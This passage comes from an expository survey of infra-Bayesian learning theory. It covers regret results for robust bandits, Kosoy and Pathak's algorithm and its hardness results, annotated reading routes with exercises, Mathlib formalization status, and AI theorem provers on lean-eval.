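|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped lever. Each such pull then loses 9.6 in expected reward, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped lever once, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret matches 99 pulls of the worse lever, each losing 0.4. It avoided the better lever, so it never learned that lever was safe. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

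Their agent also solves a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both when it is below. The program computes a separate value for each policy, so it doesn't need to translate the problem into a set of environments. The program starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this test involves no learning.

### Geometry and computation in robust bandits

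Kosoy and Pathak define credal sets using weak closure, but their learner works entirely with points in Euclidean space. In each round, the learner chooses an arm x from a ball, and an adversary chooses a distribution from the credal set for that arm. The learner then observes an outcome y from another ball D. The reward is linear in x and y. A hypothesis consists of affine constraints

Cy + Bx + d = 0

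on the mean outcome, and its credal set for x contains every distribution on D whose mean satisfies them. Such a set is automatically closed, because the mean varies continuously with the distribution. The worst-case reward depends only on the mean, so the learner never has to represent a distribution.

Regret is T times the best guarantee under the true hypothesis, minus the expected total reward over T rounds. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case.

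The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid of vectors (1, x, y) that represents the mean outcomes y it considers plausible for each arm x. It chooses the arm with the best worst-case reward, adding a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid so that the adversary has little reason to pick them. It repeats this arm until the average outcome differs too much from what the ellipsoid predicts, and then enlarges the ellipsoid, which happens only about log T times in T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is √T, compared with T^(2/3) for a simpler algorithm with blocks of fixed length. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

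Besides continuity and compactness, these rates require the solutions of the constraints to stay a fixed margin away from being tangent to D. Suppose D is the unit disk and a constraint fixes the vertical coordinate of the mean at 1 − δ. At δ = 0, the only permitted mean is the top of the disk. At δ = 0.0001, the permitted means form a horizontal segment that extends about 0.014 to either side. The segment varies continuously with δ, but near tangency an error in the constraint can produce an error in the worst-case reward more than a hundred times as large. The margin prevents this, and the regret bound depends polynomially on the inverse of the margin.

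Small changes to the shapes or constraints make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist. The problem is NP-hard if D is a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints are trilinear instead of having the simpler form above. A simplex of arms does not cause this difficulty, because the learner only needs to consider its corners and can use a standard algorithm for finitely many arms.

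A ball and a simplex of the same dimension are both compact and convex, and they are homeomorphic, so no purely topological condition on D can separate the tractable case from the hard one.

In these hard cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of hypotheses for which finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning to act well without knowing it is computationally hard.

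## Textbooks and an order of study

The theory of agents with finitely many possible actions and observations needs less mathematics than the usual textbooks cover. A diagonal argument replaces Tychonoff's theorem, the probabilities of cylinder sets determine a belief, and every policy is measurable. Most of the harder books are needed only when observations or actions can take infinitely many values. A reader who knows linear algebra and basic analysis can therefore start with a short reading list that covers only the finite case.

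### Reading lists and exercises from the field

Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in November 2023 and keeps it more or less up to date. It recommends chapters 1 to 4 of Erwin Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* for analysis, and chapters 4 to 6 of Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* for probability. The list doesn't specify an edition of Durrett's book, and chapter 4 is on martingales in the fifth edition but on random walks in the fourth. For learning theory, it recommends parts II, III, V and VIII of *Bandit Algorithms* by Lattimore and Szepesvári, and the first three chapters of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*. Kosoy warns that she has not read every item from cover to cover and that better sources may exist.

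The list has no book devoted to weak convergence, Polish spaces or optimal transport. Someone who wants to prove regret bounds can reasonably do without one, but a reader who wants to check the proofs about infradistributions needs more than the list offers.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) has the best exercises on the duality between functionals and sets of a-measures. The reader first shows that an affine function minus its value at 0 is linear, then that a continuous concave function on the line is the infimum of the affine functions above it. Later problems repeat the argument for functionals on a space of continuous functions, where the affine functions are a-measures. Readers have posted solutions to the first seven problems. Comparing answers with theirs is worthwhile because, as one of them warns, people without a background in proofs may think they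 have proved something when they haven't.

Two sets of recordings cover the surrounding theory. *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* comes with homework and notes, and Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* introduces the research programme. Readers who find these materials too difficult can try *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2023), which is written at roughly the level of a high-school probability class and includes simple exercises with answers, though the author warns of mistakes and gaps in them.

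### The short route: finite alphabets

1. **Metric spaces.** Read Kreyszig's chapter 1, and chapter 2 for normed spaces and compactness. Chapter 3, on Hilbert spaces, is on Kosoy's list, but the theory of beliefs about histories hardly uses it.
2. **Probability.** David Williams's *Probability with Martingales* is short and reaches martingales quickly. Chapters 1 to 6 and 8 to 11 cover measures, expectation, conditional expectation and the martingale convergence theorem. The reader can skip the last three chapters, which lead to the central limit theorem. Durrett covers much more and is the better reference book, but a beginner should start with his chapter 1, on measure theory, and not with chapter 4.
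3. **Duality.** Read Kreyszig's chapter 4 for the Hahn–Banach theorem, then do the infra-exercises. NTNU's *The Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem* is a short set of slides on the case of the interval [0,1], which is enough to understand why functionals correspond to measures.
4. **Agents.** Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has five parts. The first three cover the motivation, classical reinforcement learning and credal sets. The fourth replaces the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process with credal sets, and the fifth goes beyond credal sets to treat Newcomb's problem and its relatives. In the third part, the reader should use KR distance wherever the main text uses total variation.

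These five exercises test the short route:

1. Prove that a fixed horizon decides every clopen set of histories, using open covers instead of sequences. (The set and its complement are both unions of cylinder sets, and finitely many of these cover the space.) Find the step that fails when a counter replaces the lamp.
2. If the lamp has never lit before, it lights at step n with probability 1/(n+2)², whatever the agent does. Show that it never lights with probability ½. Then delete all histories in which it never lights, and explain why no measure on the remaining ones gives finite histories the same probabilities.
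3. The agent always pulls L. Under μ the lamp is always lit, and under ν there is a 20% chance that it goes out for good at step 10. For γ = 0.9, show that the total variation distance is 0.2 and the KR distance about 0.07. Show also that the difference in expected discounted utility equals the KR distance.
4. A credal set consists of the mixtures of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) on outcomes x, y and z. If z does not happen, the agent can take a sure 0.55 or a bet that pays 1 at x and 0 at y. Show that the best plan switches from the sure payoff to the bet when the utility at z passes 0.6, and that an agent that conditions every member always takes the sure payoff.
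5. An agent wants the lamp to light exactly once. Find an environment in which it has no optimal policy. Then show that an agent that wants the lamp to light at most once has a maximin policy for every set of environments.

In the fifth exercise, the set of histories in which an event occurs at most once is closed, but the set in which it occurs exactly once is not. A reader who sees why this difference matters understands how existence proofs use upper semicontinuity.

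### The long route: Polish spaces

The long route keeps the short route's probability course and adds parts of several larger books.

| Book | Read | Use | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conway, *A Course in Functional Analysis* (2nd ed., 1990) | chapters III–V, appendix C | separation theorems, weak topologies, the dual of C(X) | operator theory, from chapter VI on |
| Billingsley, *Convergence of Probability Measures* (2nd ed., 1999) | chapter 1 | weak convergence and tightness | chapters 2 and 3, on random paths |
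| Parthasarathy, *Probability Measures on Metric Spaces* (1967) | chapters I, II and V | Borel isomorphism, spaces of measures, extension, conditioning | measures on groups and Hilbert spaces |
| Aliprantis and Border, *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* (3rd ed., 2006) | chapters 3, 5, 14, 15, 17 and 18 | Hausdorff distance, duality, measures and correspondences | Riesz spaces, Banach lattices |
| Villani, *Optimal Transport: Old and New* (2009) | chapters 4–6 | couplings and KR duality | the later chapters on geometry |
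| Kechris, *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (1995) | sections 3, 4, 12, 15, 17 and 18 | Polish and standard Borel spaces, measurable selection | Polish groups |
| Bertsekas and Shreve, *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978) | chapters 7–9 | universally measurable policies | part I |

Aliprantis and Border is the best single choice among these books because it is the only one that covers both measure theory and *correspondences*, which are functions whose values are sets. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a correspondence, since it assigns a set of beliefs to each policy. But the book is dense, and Conway explains duality at a gentler pace.

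Billingsley is an easier introduction to weak convergence than Parthasarathy. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also refers readers to Billingsley's first chapter for Prokhorov's theorem, or to chapter III of Pollard's 1984 book. Most of the rest of Billingsley's book concerns random paths in continuous time, where tightness also requires a limit on how fast the paths oscillate. An agent's history has discrete steps, so a bound at each step is enough. Parthasarathy's book is older and drier but more relevant to the theory of agents.

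For Kolmogorov's extension theorem, Theorem 15.26 of Aliprantis and Border is a better reference than Billingsley's other textbook, *Probability and Measure*. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, cite it for a general version and note that Billingsley covers only special cases, such as real-valued outcomes. For the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, Marion refers to Theorem 8.24 in Kallenberg's *Foundations of Modern Probability*. Cohn's *Measure Theory* has a more detailed proof, but only for constant kernels, so it doesn't cover agents whose observations depend on their history.

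Villani's book is about a thousand pages long and written for doctoral students in mathematics, as *Wasserstein GAN and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* notes, and is free on his website. The *Optimal Transport Notes* from Cambridge are also free, but lighter, and reach duality in the third chapter. Kechris's book and the one by Bertsekas and Shreve can wait until the reader has a problem with continuous actions or an adversary who chooses the exact reading.

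Five exercises for the long route:

1. Prove that the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 form a Polish space. (Continued fractions match them with infinite sequences of positive integers, as a counter might show.)
2. Consider all beliefs about a counter under which the number at step t has mean at most t + 1, for every t. Show that they form a compact set in the weak topology, and that the set is no longer closed if the means must equal t + 1.
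3. For bounded functions on the natural numbers, compare ½f(0) + ½ inf f with ½f(0) + ½ lim inf f. Show that a set of a-measures represents the first but not the second, and that neither is an inframeasure under Diffractor's repaired definition.
4. Prove that for any two distributions on Polish spaces and any continuous nonnegative cost, some coupling has the lowest expected cost. lean-eval's *Monge–Kantorovich existence theorem* outlines a solution: the couplings form a compact set by Prokhorov's theorem, and the expected cost is lower semicontinuous.
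5. A dial shows s, the agent chooses a position a, both lie in [0,1], and the reward r(s, a) is continuous. Prove that the largest optimal position is a Borel function of s. (It is at least c exactly when the best reward over a ≥ c equals the best reward overall.) Explain what fails if r is only a Borel function.

Two papers make good final tests. The lemmas of Caprio and colleagues on the space of credal sets are short and use most of the material in the route. A reader who has finished either route can follow the minimax theorem of Lattimore and Szepesvári, except for its appeal to Tychonoff's theorem. Lattimore and Szepesvári criticize an earlier proof of a related result for leaving unclear on which space the priors are defined, whether the regret is measurable and whether the set of distributions is compact. After the long route, a reader should be able to find gaps like these without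 help.

### What Mathlib contains

A reader can check many of the standard theorems against Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean. Its documentation includes *Compact sets and compact spaces*, *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals*, *Prokhorov theorem* and *Formalization of Sion's version of the von Neumann minimax theorem*.

| Theorem | Section that explains it | Status in Mathlib |
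|---|---|---|
| Tychonoff | The space of infinite histories | included |
| Carathéodory, Ionescu-Tulcea | How a policy and an environment determine a probability measure | included |
| Kolmogorov extension | How a policy and an environment determine a probability measure | proved in Lean; transfer to Mathlib under way in December 2025 |
| Riesz–Markov | Weak convergence, duality and compact sets of beliefs | included, for locally compact Hausdorff spaces |
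| Tight sets have compact closure | Weak convergence, duality and compact sets of beliefs | included, for all Hausdorff spaces |
| Regular conditional probabilities | Conditioning and updating | included |
| Sion | Optimal policies and minimax theorems | included |
| Existence of an optimal coupling | Distances between beliefs | missing in June 2026; AI systems have proved it in Lean |

The formal version is sometimes more general than the textbooks. The extension theorem of Degenne and colleagues allows a different set of outcomes at each time, and they found almost no textbook that does. For Sion's theorem, Mathlib follows Komiya's three-page *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988), which is worth reading on either route. The Lean proof first treats two strategies of the player whose strategy set need not be compact, then finitely many, then all.

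Lean proofs are a poor first introduction because much of their length deals with details that a textbook rightly ignores. For instance, Marion had to distinguish (X×Y)×Z from X×(Y×Z), which made it hard even to state that one applies n kernels in a row.

### When a model can write the proof

AI systems now routinely prove textbook theorems of this kind. The public benchmark lean-eval consists of theorems that can mostly be stated using Mathlib and that the benchmark's organizers expect to be hard for public models. Its problems include the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer, Schauder and Kakutani. Three AI provers, from ByteDance, Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, proved the existence of optimal couplings on June 2 and 3, 2026. By September, Axiom Prover led lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 problems solved.

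In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) argues that a theorist's work moves from the steps of a proof to the theorem's statement and hypotheses. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Coretto formalized five classical results of statistics and counted 32 conditions with mathematical content. The cited sources stated 22 of them and assumed 9 without stating them. The last corresponds to a real gap in a standard argument, which applied a law of large numbers at a random point, although the law holds with probability 1 only for each fixed point separately.

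The same confusion arises easily with conditional probabilities, because each event can have its own exceptional set of readings. A student must be able to notice whether "for every event" comes before or after "with probability 1", whoever writes the proof.

The history of infradistributions supports Coretto's view, with a qualification. Lean would have rejected Diffractor's first proof of duality on Polish spaces, but it would have accepted a correct proof of the same theorem with the original condition on almost-supports. Seeing that this condition is too strict takes an example of a reasonable belief that it excludes.

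Coretto, a professional statistician, reports learning more about theorems he had known for years by formalizing them than by deriving them by hand, though he doesn't claim that his five cases are representative. But beginners still have to learn what a plausible hypothesis looks like, and writing some proofs themselves is probably the best way to do it. They can then test their understanding by removing one hypothesis from an exercise, predicting whether the statement is still true, and asking a prover model for a proof or a counterexample.
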